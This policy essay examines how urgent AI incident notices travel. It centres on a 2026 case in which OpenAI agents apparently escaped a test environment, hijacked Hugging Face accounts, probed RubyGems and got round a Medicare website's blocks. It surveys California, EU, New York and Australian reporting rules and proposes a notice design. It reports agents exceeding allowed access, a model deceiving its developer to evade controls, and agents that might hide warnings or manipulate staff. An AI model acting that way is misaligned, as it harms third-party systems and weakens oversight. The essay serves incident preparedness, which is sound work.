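The harm appears to have been small. Services Australia rated the incident as low in impact, and the deputy prime minister called its effect relatively minor. That makes it easier to excuse how slowly the notice moved up through government, but on 10 September officials could have known this only by trusting OpenAI's account, and on the 18th the agency was still checking its logs to make sure that account was complete. Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, together with a review of how the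 government handles AI-related cyber incidents.

### What Hugging Face and OpenAI knew in July

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its systems. It could not alert the agents' developer because it didn't know which company that was, or whether the attack was deliberate. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and on 16 July published a notice that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

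OpenAI had some earlier signs of trouble. Muncaster (2026) reports in *OpenAI*, an Infosecurity Magazine article, that the company opened a security incident on 5 July over its agents' activity on an internal system. The response team did not recognize how significant the activity was. The alert path failed at detection, before the company had any warning to pass on.

The table combines two accounts of how the companies then made contact. For *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, the Reuters journalists Satter, Seetharaman and Cai spoke to Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf and several unnamed people. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the blogger Willison (2026), lists dates from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference in August.

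| Date in July | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | Detects the intrusion and stops it | Does not know that its agents are responsible |
| 16 | Announces the attack without knowing who was behind it | Asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI |
| 18–19 | Still does not know | Finds evidence in its logs that its agents had escaped a test environment |
| 20 | Tells OpenAI that it has already cancelled certain stolen login credentials | Had found those credentials in its investigation, and now realises that the two incidents are one |
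| 21 | Its chief executive says he believes OpenAI had no malicious intent | Announces publicly that its models were responsible |

Accounts differ on when OpenAI and Hugging Face first spoke. Wolf and three of Reuters' other sources said it was on or around 20 July, but OpenAI said in its talk that it contacted Hugging Face on the 16th. Both could be true in a sense, because OpenAI's question on the 16th was one that any worried customer might ask. Wolf may not have known about it, or may have counted only the conversation about who was responsible.

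OpenAI told Reuters that its report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when asked to name them, so it is unclear whether the company disputes the date of first contact or something else. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI commissioned an independent review from two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, but asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period ended before either company made contact, so the review doesn't settle the date.

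By either account, OpenAI told Hugging Face about its role at least a week after the attack ended. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, puts the delay at roughly ten days from the start of the intrusion. More telephone lines between the companies would have made little difference. If OpenAI's account is right, they were already in touch on 16 July but took four more days to realise they were investigating the same attack. They found out almost by accident, when OpenAI asked for help cancelling credentials that no longer worked.

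A fuller exchange on the 16th might have revealed the connection sooner, but this is hard to judge. OpenAI seems to have found the credentials only in the following days, so it might not have recognised them earlier. But it asked only whether it was a victim, and if it had also searched its own records for traffic to Hugging Face that day, it might have found the connection before the weekend.

### Reaching the developer from outside

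If Hugging Face had recognised OpenAI's agents on Saturday 11 July and wanted OpenAI to stop them, one option would have been OpenAI's service for reporting security flaws. OpenAI aims to acknowledge such reports within three business days, which is slower than Services Australia's much-criticised daily check. A report sent that Saturday could have gone unacknowledged until Wednesday, two days after the attack ended.

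Hugging Face might also have been unsure whether its report belonged there. The service covers flaws in OpenAI's products, and OpenAI directs reports about unsafe model behaviour to other channels. An agent attacking somebody else's servers doesn't fit clearly into either category, so a victim would have to work out where to report it during the attack.

How outsiders reach OpenAI matters because several noticed its agents' activity before the company did. In September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May. OpenAI then privately notified Hugging Face of the activity he had flagged, about four months after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. OpenAI said it had already disclosed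 the May event in its August report on the incident. Researchers told Reuters that the activity appeared to go further than that report described.

Something similar happened with RubyGems, a public library of software. Two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI employees learned of their agents' role there only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, had found it. In cases like these, the developer learns of the incident from an outsider's message, and a delay in receiving that message delays any notice the developer might then send to victims.

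### A timetable for publication

On 16 September, six days after emailing Services Australia, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. OpenAI had promised one earlier that month, after confirming that its agents were behind an incident on a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known about the incident for weeks without disclosing it.

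Any OpenAI employee can now flag a possible incident. Safety and alignment staff then investigate what happened, what remains unknown and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and decide whether to publish a report. The report covers what happened, how OpenAI discovered it and any harm, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks with different timetables.

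| Track | Cases | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Those that need little further investigation | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | Those that need more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, or "slow track" | Complex ones, including those where OpenAI may have to notify a third party | No fixed time |

OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible for incidents on the slow track. It has said the Hugging Face attack would have gone on this track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The Medicare breach presumably belonged there too, which would explain why it was not among the six reports OpenAI released with the framework.

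The framework should speed up publication. OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been irregular, often because it waited until it had several cases to report together. One of the six cases dated from October 2025, eleven months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The company now plans to publish "even when we haven't fully explained or mitigated the behaviour", as quoted in ANI's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*. When it adopted this policy for public disclosures, OpenAI had just spent at least 29 days establishing the facts before notifying Services Australia. Kwon accepted the same principle for private notices a few weeks later.

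### Why publication is not notification

Published reports inform researchers, officials and other developers about how models misbehave, while notices are meant for the organisation that has to fix a vulnerability, search its logs or warn its users. The timetable covers published reports, and the two deadlines apply to the cases least likely to have an outside victim.

OpenAI has a good reason to delay publication when an incident has a victim. Publishing the Medicare case in August would have revealed a flaw in a government website that was still online. But publication has to wait until the victim has dealt with the problem, which is a reason to notify the victim quickly. A private email in August would have carried much less risk than publication.

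Publication may also fail to reach the victim. OpenAI generally withholds the names of affected organisations when it needs to protect them, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. An agency that reads about an unnamed government website cannot tell that the website is its own. OpenAI also would not learn whether the right person had seen a blog post, because readers are not asked to acknowledge it.

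The two kinds of message got mixed up in Canberra. On 18 September a staffer in Gallagher's office read news coverage of the framework and emailed McDonald to ask whether the six-day or 12-day deadline applied to the Medicare breach. The government feared that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready. McDonald said he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about it without mutual agreement. If OpenAI's notice had said when it planned to publish, the staffer would not have had to guess from the news.

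OpenAI sends private notices separately from the framework. It notified organisations about its agents' activity on a rolling basis as its review continued, reaching dozens by 25 September and more than 100 by October. When the framework was released, OpenAI was still working on how to report incidents to the US government.

Publication, however, could reach a company that a private notice could not, because Hugging Face had no developer to write to on 16 July. Like an official issuing a public warning, Hugging Face did not know who would see its announcement. If OpenAI's account is right, the announcement prompted a query from the responsible company the same day.

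## What do the rules on AI incidents say about the route of a notice?

OpenAI spent at least 29 days checking facts before it told Services Australia about the Medicare breach, and Australia had no dedicated AI incident rules to set a deadline. California and the European Union already had such rules, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. All three sets of rules are fairly precise about which incidents a developer must report and how soon, but much less precise about how the developer should send the notice.

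### Reporting, sharing and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body that six large AI developers belong to, distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is an ongoing exchange of knowledge, such as a new way to get past a model's safeguards. Incident reporting is formally notifying an authority after a qualifying event, usually because a law requires it. Incident response is containing an incident and recovering from it while it is happening.

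An urgent AI incident notice is part of incident response, because its recipient has to act quickly, but the laws mostly deal with reporting. A regulator that hears of an incident two weeks later can look for patterns and check how the developer behaved, but it can't do much about an agent that has already left the victim's network. One message can serve for both response and reporting if it arrives quickly enough.

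The Forum also warns that a duty to report doesn't give anyone the capacity to act on the reports. It recommends that institutions appoint staff and write procedures for responding when they set up the reporting duty.

### Which incidents count

California's law, SB 53, applies to developers that have used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, or have begun such a training run. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies, list four kinds of incident that these developers must report:

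- a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, that leads to death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, except in tests designed to provoke deception

An analysis for the California Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Medicare breach would probably not have qualified, because it injured nobody and the agent got around the website's blocks rather than OpenAI's.

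The European Union's AI Act covers models deployed in the EU that took at least 10²⁵ calculations to train. Its Code of Practice sets out one way to comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it. Meta declined to sign, so it must show that it complies by other means. Signatories must report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches, deaths, and serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A breach like the one in Australia could fall under this list if it happened in Europe, although a developer might argue that it wasn't serious.

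The Forum wants narrow definitions because too many minor reports can hide the important ones. Its members have an interest in narrow definitions, since they would have to write the reports, but the risk of alert fatigue is real. The Forum suggests that developers share near misses voluntarily instead. Leaving this voluntary is a problem because a warning is often most useful before anyone has been hurt.

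California has a faster rule for imminent danger, but it may miss some of these cases. It applies when a developer learns that a "critical safety incident" could soon kill or seriously injure someone. The event must already be one of the four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them involve harm that has already occurred. Suppose a developer finds its agent inside a hospital's network, changing drug doses, but no patient has received a wrong dose yet. As worded, the faster rule seems to apply only if the agent also deceived its developer.

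### How long a developer has

California normally allows 15 days for a notice, but only 24 hours if there is imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. The EU Code allows two days for disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Ten days is reasonable for a report that has to establish whether a model was involved in a death, though it would be a strange limit for an alarm.

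The 15-day deadline in SB 53 runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, although the California Assembly analysis counts it from the incident itself. If SB 53 had covered the Medicare breach, counting from the US date of the breach would have set the deadline at 3 July, more than five weeks before OpenAI's security team documented the breach. Counting from discovery would have set it at 27 August at the latest, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email. Counting from discovery is more practical, since nobody can report what they don't know about, but it gives more time to a developer that rarely checks its agents' logs.

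Even 24 hours may be too long when the notice concerns a security flaw. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between detecting a flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The article gives no source for his figures, and they presumably describe a typical case. If they are roughly right, a developer that takes the full 24 hours could easily warn the victim only after somebody else has found the same flaw.

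The Forum, however, argues for timelines that leave room for thorough analysis. It says short deadlines produce unreliable reports if they assume the developer already knows the root cause. OpenAI's Jason Kwon drew nearly the opposite lesson from the Medicare case, saying it was better to inform people with partial information.

A short first notice with a fuller report later would meet both concerns, and the EU Code partly works this way. While an incident is unresolved, signatories send an intermediate report at least every four weeks, and a final one within 60 days of resolving it. Kodama and Chen write that reports must include a root cause analysis, the chain of events and any corrective measures. A developer can hardly have all of this two days after a power cut, so the two-day limit makes sense only if the first notice can be incomplete.

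### Where the notice goes

SB 53 required California's emergency services office, Cal OES, to set up a way for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents, according to the bill text on the website of Sidley, a law firm. The Cal OES page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a secure web portal and shows a QR code for it. Large developers submit their quarterly summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI through the same portal as urgent reports. The page doesn't give a telephone number or explain whether anyone watches the portal at night.

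Notices of imminent danger can go to an agency other than Cal OES. Kodama and Chen's table lists the 24-hour limit for these notices under reports to Cal OES, but the clause they quote requires the developer to inform "an authority" that is "appropriate based on the nature of that incident", which can be any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. It seems the developer must also report to Cal OES, because the 15-day rule covers every critical safety incident.

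This flexibility is useful because the police can do more about some dangers and a health agency more about others. But it also leaves the most urgent notices in California with the least definite intake point. If the developer finds its agent in the hospital's network at 9 p.m. on a Friday, somebody has to work out which agency is appropriate and then find a number that it answers at that hour.

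None of the incident duties in Kodama and Chen's guide requires the developer to tell the hospital. Other laws may, for example if the agent has copied patients' records. Under the AI rules alone, the hospital would depend on the authority to pass the warning on, which adds another step to the path and another desk that must be staffed at night.

The office that receives reports could also change. Cal OES can designate federal reporting rules that are equivalent to California's or stricter, according to the text of the law on CounselStack, a legal research site. If it does, some developers might report to a federal agency instead, and old contact lists would be wrong.

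In Europe, signatories send their reports to the European AI Office. Kodama and Chen link to the office's online tool for whistleblowers but give no address or telephone number for a developer's incident reports.

Cal OES must also publish anonymised annual reports on the incidents it hears about, starting by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The reports go to the governor and legislature, and must leave out anything that would compromise public safety or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. They could show how often serious incidents happen, but a victim is unlikely to recognise its own case in them.

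### Receipts and fallbacks

EU financial supervisors have to acknowledge every incident report, and US nuclear plants have a list of fallbacks to use if a line fails. Neither the SB 53 reporting clause that Kodama and Chen quote nor the Cal OES page includes either provision. The portal may well show a confirmation when somebody submits a form, but it would be automatic. Kodama and Chen don't mention acknowledgements or fallbacks for the EU Code or the RAISE Act either, but their guide is short and could easily have left them out.

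SB 53 requires large developers to let certain employees report dangers anonymously within the company, and to give whoever makes a report monthly updates on the investigation. Monthly updates would be far too slow for an emergency. The reporting clause gives a company that warns the state no similar right to a reply.

A missing fallback matters more when the deadline is short. Suppose the California portal is down for 26 hours, as long as the Rogers outage in Canada. That is about 7% of a 15-day limit, so the developer can wait. It would be more than a third of a 72-hour limit and longer than a 24-hour one.

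California's 24-hour rule doesn't require the developer to use the portal, so the developer can telephone, send an email or drive to a police station. The last fallback for nuclear plants similarly allows any method that works. But the California rule requires only that the developer "disclose" the incident, and an email that nobody opens until Monday might arguably count. A large developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which gives it a reason to keep proof that it sent something, but less reason to check that anybody read it.

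The table puts the five questions to each set of rules. "Guide" means Kodama and Chen's summary.

| | California, SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | New York, RAISE Act | Australia, planned standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Serious harm or disruption, or a serious cybersecurity breach | Broadly similar to California's | Incidents such as misaligned behaviour |
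| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours | "Rapid", with no figure yet |
| Intake point | Cal OES portal, or an appropriate authority for imminent danger | European AI Office | Not in the guide | Not yet specified |
| Acknowledgement | None in the reporting clause or on the Cal OES page | Not in the guide | Not in the guide | Not yet specified |
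| Fallback | None in the reporting clause or on the Cal OES page | Not in the guide | Not in the guide | Not yet specified |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Signatories expected to comply since August 2025, with enforcement due from August 2026 | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Not yet law |

### Warnings from outsiders and employees

Outsiders noticed several of OpenAI's incidents before the company did, so it matters whether they also have a way to report incidents. In California they can use the Cal OES portal, although it may attract hoaxes, as the Services Australia inbox did.

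The EU Code requires developers that sign it to tell the businesses and people who use their models which reporting channels are available. That would help a company whose own AI assistant starts to misbehave, but it would do little for a victim that, like Hugging Face in July, doesn't know whose agents are attacking it.

Employees can sometimes send a warning even if their company hasn't decided to. California law protects staff who assess or manage risks if they tell the state's attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It also protects any employee in the state who reports a violation of the law to a government agency. In Europe, signatories of the Code promise not to retaliate against people who take such information to the authorities.

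These routes don't depend on the company's management, so they are out-of-band when management is the obstacle. But they are unlikely to be fast. Kodama and Chen suggest that employees consider consulting a lawyer first, which is sensible for the employee but could take days. The attorney general and federal authorities are also separate from Cal OES, so they may have to forward a warning before it reaches the people who handle incidents.

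### Australia's eighteen recommendations

The Australian government commissioned a rapid review of its own arrangements when it announced the Medicare breach. The review's *Terms of Reference*, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet published on 24 September 2026, include reporting "obligations, thresholds, pathways, and systems", escalation within government, and what AI companies should have to tell the government.

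On 10 November the Australian government published 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. The third is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by AI agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The quoted wording doesn't specify a deadline, recipient or channel. The recommendations create no new duty and set no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes. The government has kept the full report secret, so any detailed conclusions the reviewers reached about reporting pathways aren't public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese suggested the secrecy was for national security reasons.

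The government's plans go further than "consider". It wants a new regulator that could penalise companies that don't "rapidly" notify it of cybersecurity incidents, according to ACS's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, an Associated Press story on Boston 25 News, reports that planned national standards would also require rapid notice of "misaligned behavior". That would cover more than cybersecurity incidents, because a model can act against its developer's intentions without breaking into anything.

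HeadTopics reports that the standards would require a proper mode of notification, which is the closest any of these plans comes to a rule about the route. It adds that companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties. This could encourage companies to warn, since a company that fears punishment may delay its notice. But companies can't rely on the protection until they know what "in time" means.

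The plan for a reporting duty became public before the breach did. *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* (cmwlsn, 2026) described it on 18 September, six days before Albanese's announcement. Officials had confirmed the breach a few days earlier, but they had probably started work on the proposal before that.

EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) reports that the regulator was still at the planning stage on 20 November. The government expected to announce details of the standards by the end of 2026 and to introduce them in parliament in 2027. Until the law passes, a developer whose agent breaks into an Australian website has to decide for itself whom to notify and by when, much as OpenAI did.

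The Medicare case suggests why the choice of recipient needs a rule. HeadTopics reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in September, about a week before the company formally told the government about the breach. It is unclear whether Altman knew of the breach at the time, but if he did, he had a direct path to one of the most senior people in the government and didn't use it.

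The Australian Federal Police said they had opened no criminal investigation because they had "not received a formal report of crime". By then the breach had been public for more than a month. A notice to one part of a government doesn't necessarily count as a notice to another, even when the incident is public.

ACS, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to investigate serious AI incidents. ACS has an interest in more hiring of such workers, but the Frontier Model Forum, whose members would face investigation, makes much the same point about capacity.

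### Between developers

In March 2025 the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the first stage. The agreement covers information about flaws in models and their safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes.

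The Forum chose this narrow scope partly because companies stop sharing if they expect it to bring penalties, lawsuits or an advantage to a competitor. For the same reason, it doesn't want voluntary sharing to trigger a legal duty to report. Keeping the two separate would protect information sharing among developers, but five competitors could then know about a danger before any authority does.

According to the Forum, the first year of sharing led to concrete safety improvements at member companies, though its brief doesn't describe any of them. The brief also doesn't explain how the Forum would handle an urgent message, such as which channel a member should use at night, who would answer and what happens if nobody does. The agreement is for continuous exchange, so it may not need such procedures. A developer that wanted to warn a competitor within the hour would probably still need a direct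 telephone number.

The first stage of sharing was also limited to six companies. It did not include Hugging Face or xAI, although xAI has signed the EU Code. OpenAI, one of the six, was responsible for the agents in the July attack, but the victim, Hugging Face, had no access to the arrangement. If Hugging Face had been able to send all six a description of what it was seeing, OpenAI would have received it several days before the public announcement.

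The Forum is working to include other frontier AI companies and is exploring what it could share with governments. It warns that information can fail to reach the people who need it because "no one has been clearly designated to receive or act on" it. A company that mainly hosts other people's models may not count as a frontier developer, so a company like Hugging Face could still be left out.

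## How should urgent AI incident notices be sent and received?

The laws on AI incidents largely let the sender choose how to deliver an urgent notice. Most published proposals do the same, because they deal mainly with when to send an alert or what a report should contain.

### Proposals for the trigger and the route

Hastings-Woodhouse describes a delivery route in the most detail. She imagines a single US government project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at every kind of mental task. The project's technical staff would be the first to notice a dangerous capability, so she would adapt CRITIC, the US priority system for urgent intelligence, to carry their warnings. Government officials and contractors could write a message, and the NSA would deliver it to the President and the relevant project teams at the same time. She also suggests drills based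 on the State Department's CRITIC exercises, which aim to deliver a simulated message in under ten minutes.

This plan names the senders, the carrier and the recipients, but it doesn't name a fallback for when the NSA's system is down or say who has to acknowledge a message. After the alarm, one senior member of staff, on a rota, would be the "sole intermediary" for any order to pause training. A junior engineer's request and the President's order would both go through that person, and both would fail if the person were ill or asleep. Having a deputy would largely solve this.

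The plan also assumes that everyone works on the same project, but a developer, a regulator and a hospital don't share a carrier or a chain of command. They could still copy its fixed list of recipients, simultaneous delivery and ten-minute target.

Gomez and colleagues address only what should trigger a notice. They use eight criteria to sort incidents into those that need an international response ("escalate"), those that call for sharing information or offering support ("alert") and those that need neither ("discard"). Some events count as "escalate" before anyone has shown that they caused harm: a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a model's weights, or a developer's loss of control. California's faster rule, by contrast, mostly applies after harm has begun. Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents and got five escalations,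 two alerts and three discards.

Whether somebody could prevent harm by acting soon is a better test for an urgent notice than whether the incident calls for international action, as two of the framework's cases suggest. Security researchers needed less than three minutes to get into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and obtained about 1.5 million login tokens. This counts as an "alert" because little harm had occurred, but Moltbook needed to know at once. In the other case, OpenAI allegedly did not tell the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The framework excludes this case because AI didn't cause the attack, yet a call to the police could have mattered a great deal.

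In December 2025, 36 experts from 12 countries met in London to discuss preparedness for serious AI incidents, as part of the Athens Roundtable. *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a summary by the organiser, the non-profit The Future Society, reports that many organisations have response plans they have never tested. Staff may have forgotten their training, and uncertainty about who is in charge wastes time in a crisis. The summary recommends drills, and recommends that developers show they can respond to an incident before they release a high-risk system. These ideas had notable support at the meeting but were not a consensus. They also don't specify a route for urgent notices, so an organisation could follow all of them and still have to work out whom to telephone.

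No published proposal covers the whole delivery route, so the design below fills the gaps with practices from nuclear plants, ships, alarm companies and public warning. Applying them to AI incidents is an inference, and nobody has tested the combination there. The time limits are judgements that drills might well change.

### A design by severity

The most important distinction is whether the recipient has minutes or days to act.

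| | Imminent danger | A day or more to act |
|---|---|---|
| Example | An agent is changing drug doses in a hospital | An agent found a flaw in a website, and there is no sign that anyone is exploiting it |
| Primary path | A telephone call to a staffed duty desk | A web portal |
| Second path | A signed written notice, sent at the same time | A mailbox or telephone line that somebody monitors and that works when the portal is down |
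| Acknowledgement | A named person repeats the main facts within ten minutes | An automatic receipt at once, then a reply from a named person within one working day |
| If none comes | Call a second authority and keep trying the first | Telephone the duty desk |

For imminent danger, the call and the written notice make up for each other's weaknesses. The call can wake somebody, and the person who answers can ask questions. But a list of server addresses is hard to dictate at night, and a voice is weak evidence of who is calling. The written notice carries the details, and its digital signature shows who sent it.

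A developer should warn both the victim and the authority. If only one person is free to make calls, that person should call the victim first. Nuclear plants likewise notify local agencies before the federal regulator. The second authority might be the national cyber security centre or the police. It may have less power to stop the harm, so the developer should keep trying to reach the first.

When senders are unsure which column applies, telephoning is safer. The duty officer can move the case to the slower column, so a mistake results in only one unnecessary call. Wrongly choosing the slower column could leave a warning in a queue all weekend.

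A person still has to read the notices in the slower column. A portal can issue a receipt for a notice that nobody opens, so the sender should treat a missing human reply as a failure. A backup mailbox that staff read once a day, as at Services Australia, would be just about good enough for these notices but useless for imminent danger.

NVIDIA's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), relies on the company's security bulletin to warn other developers in cases of severe risk. A bulletin can reach developers that NVIDIA doesn't know are affected. But NVIDIA can't tell who has read it, so a developer in immediate danger should also get a call.

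Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, points out that some kinds of loss of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. For accidental cases, such as automated systems that drive each other out of control, he proposes automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading on stock exchanges. A notice would then follow the automatic stop, mainly to keep anyone from switching the system back on too early.

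### Reaching a developer at night

Outsiders noticed several of the 2026 incidents before OpenAI did, so a developer's channels for receiving urgent notices matter as much as its channels for sending them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) looked for reporting channels in the published safety frameworks of eleven developers. Six clearly described one and five didn't mention any. The companies may have channels that these documents leave out, but a victim searching the web would also have trouble finding them.

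A channel also doesn't guarantee a quick answer. Anthropic offers an email address for safety issues, while Amazon describes security centres that operate around the clock. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a study of how people report flaws in AI, lists other places to send a report, including the AI Incident Database and a form run by MITRE. The database collects incidents that have appeared in the news, which is useful for research, but a victim's report there doesn't alert anyone who can stop the attack.

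*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an early warning system in the United States, recommends that developers write clear intake procedures for independent researchers, based on their existing policies for reporting software flaws. Those policies usually allow days for a reply, so each large developer should also publish an emergency telephone number that a person answers at any hour. That person needs to be able to reach somebody who can stop an agent or cut off a customer's access.

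The developer's desk can verify a regulator by calling back on a number it already holds. It can't do this for a stranger, but it can take the first step without knowing who the caller is. If a victim gives the time of the attack and the server's address, the desk can search the developer's own logs for matching traffic, and a match would support the warning. The desk should ask for more proof only before a drastic step, such as switching off a service that thousands of customers use.

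The case is harder when the victim doesn't know whose agent is attacking, as happened to Hugging Face in July. Gomez and colleagues describe another example, in which an AI agent publicly targeted a volunteer who had rejected its changes to a piece of software. Nobody identified the agent's operator or underlying model.

Here a national duty desk could take one call and pass a description of the attack to every large developer. Each would have to reply "ours", "not ours" or "still checking", and the desk must not take silence as "not ours". If ten developers each answer within an hour 90% of the time, independently of one another, all ten will do so only 35% of the time. The desk would therefore have to phone the developers that haven't replied. Even replies from every developer wouldn't cover agents that run on freely downloadable models, because the developers of those models have no logs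 to search.

### The contact directory

Both directions depend on a directory that somebody has prepared before the incident. An entry needs to tell the caller:

- the duty desk's numbers, on at least two carriers
- what the desk can do itself and whom it can wake
- how to check the organisation's digital signature
- which authority to call if nobody answers
- when somebody last tested the entry.

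The list should include companies that rent out computing power. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that these companies can restrict the hardware a runaway model needs to spread. The paper also suggests that developers find and vet outside experts in advance, so that developers can ask them for help in an emergency. The list should include those experts' numbers too.

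No directory can list every possible victim. A developer might need to reach any of thousands of hospitals, so for most of them the directory would list a national health or cyber security desk that keeps its own hospital contacts. Going through that desk adds a step, but the developer can try the hospital's public switchboard at the same time.

It makes sense to keep two versions of the contact list. The public one would give a single emergency number for each organisation. The restricted one would add direct lines and the names of people on call, which would attract nuisance calls if everyone had them. The IAEA withholds its emergency contacts for the same reason. Each organisation should print the restricted version, and the body that maintains it should ring every number a few times a year.

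Foreign authorities need entries as well. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay by a humanitarian worker, asks who would keep channels open between governments if their normal lines were compromised. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, recommends setting up diplomatic back-channels beforehand because leaders in a crisis have little time to negotiate from scratch. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* proposes a technical channel that would open before any government publicly blamed another country. Officials could then compare limited evidence privately and might avoid accusing the wrong state.

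### The first message

The first message needs only enough information for the recipient to start acting. Sidhu and colleagues propose a report template that is a good basis for this message. It separates initial, follow-up and final reports, and lets the sender mark certain facts as known, estimated or unknown. A developer can then send an incomplete notice and still be honest about what it hasn't checked.

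Their template is for reports to an outside body, though. It marks the model's name and version with an asterisk, apparently as required fields, but not the sender's contact details. Hugging Face, for example, couldn't have named the model in July. An urgent form should require contact details and make the model's name and version optional, because a recipient can act without the model's name but needs a telephone number to ask questions.

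The template also has the receiving body assign an identification number. If a developer warns a hospital and two authorities at once, one incident could end up with three numbers. The sender should therefore choose the number, and recipients can add their own later.

A first message about the hospital might contain the following.

| Line | Example |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 204.1, Saturday, 2:05 a.m. |
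| Sender | The developer's name, the engineer's name and a mobile number |
| What is happening | Our AI agent has changed drug doses on your medication server (known) |
| Who is at risk | Patients on your wards; number unknown |
| What to do now | Stop using doses from the server and check them against printed charts |
| What we have done | Stopped the agent at 2:01 (known); it may have made other changes (unknown) |
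| Next update | 2:30, by telephone |

An engineer can read this message aloud in under a minute. It leaves out how the agent got in, because the nurse checking the doses doesn't need to know, and anyone else who saw the message could misuse that information.

### A path the AI system can't reach

At least one path has to be out-of-band. This takes extra care with AI incidents, because the system the warning is about may have access to the other paths.

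Many companies give AI agents permission to read mail, post in chat or edit shared documents. An agent with these permissions could delete a warning, change the telephone number in it or read the plan for shutting the agent down. Even an agent that isn't hostile might hide a warning, for example by filing an unusual message from a stranger as spam while tidying an inbox.

A developer can add a row to its dependency list that records which AI systems can read, change or switch off each path. At least one path should have no entry in that row. A mobile phone on an outside network and a printed directory would usually qualify. A second chat program wouldn't qualify if an agent with access to the first also has an account on it.

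The receiving end needs the same check. A busy intake point may well use AI to sort its messages, and letting a model judge the urgency of a complaint about itself would be unwise. Keyword rules or a different developer's model would be better, and urgent calls should go straight to a person.

People can be a weak point too. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that whoever carries out pause orders should have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it has learned to manipulate people. The same precaution seems sensible for a developer's duty officer, but a small company would find it hard to follow because the staff who understand a model best are usually those who work with it all day.

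### Two o'clock on a Saturday morning

In this invented case, a developer has followed the design and its mail and chat are down. The times are only plausible guesses.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2:00 | An alarm tells the night engineer that an agent is sending unusual traffic to a hospital. Company mail and chat stopped working twenty minutes earlier. |
| 2:01 | She stops the agent and cancels its logins. |
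| 2:03 | The logs show that it changed drug doses. Her printed instructions let her send a notice about imminent danger without a manager's approval. She rings the incident manager at home from a mobile phone outside the company network. |
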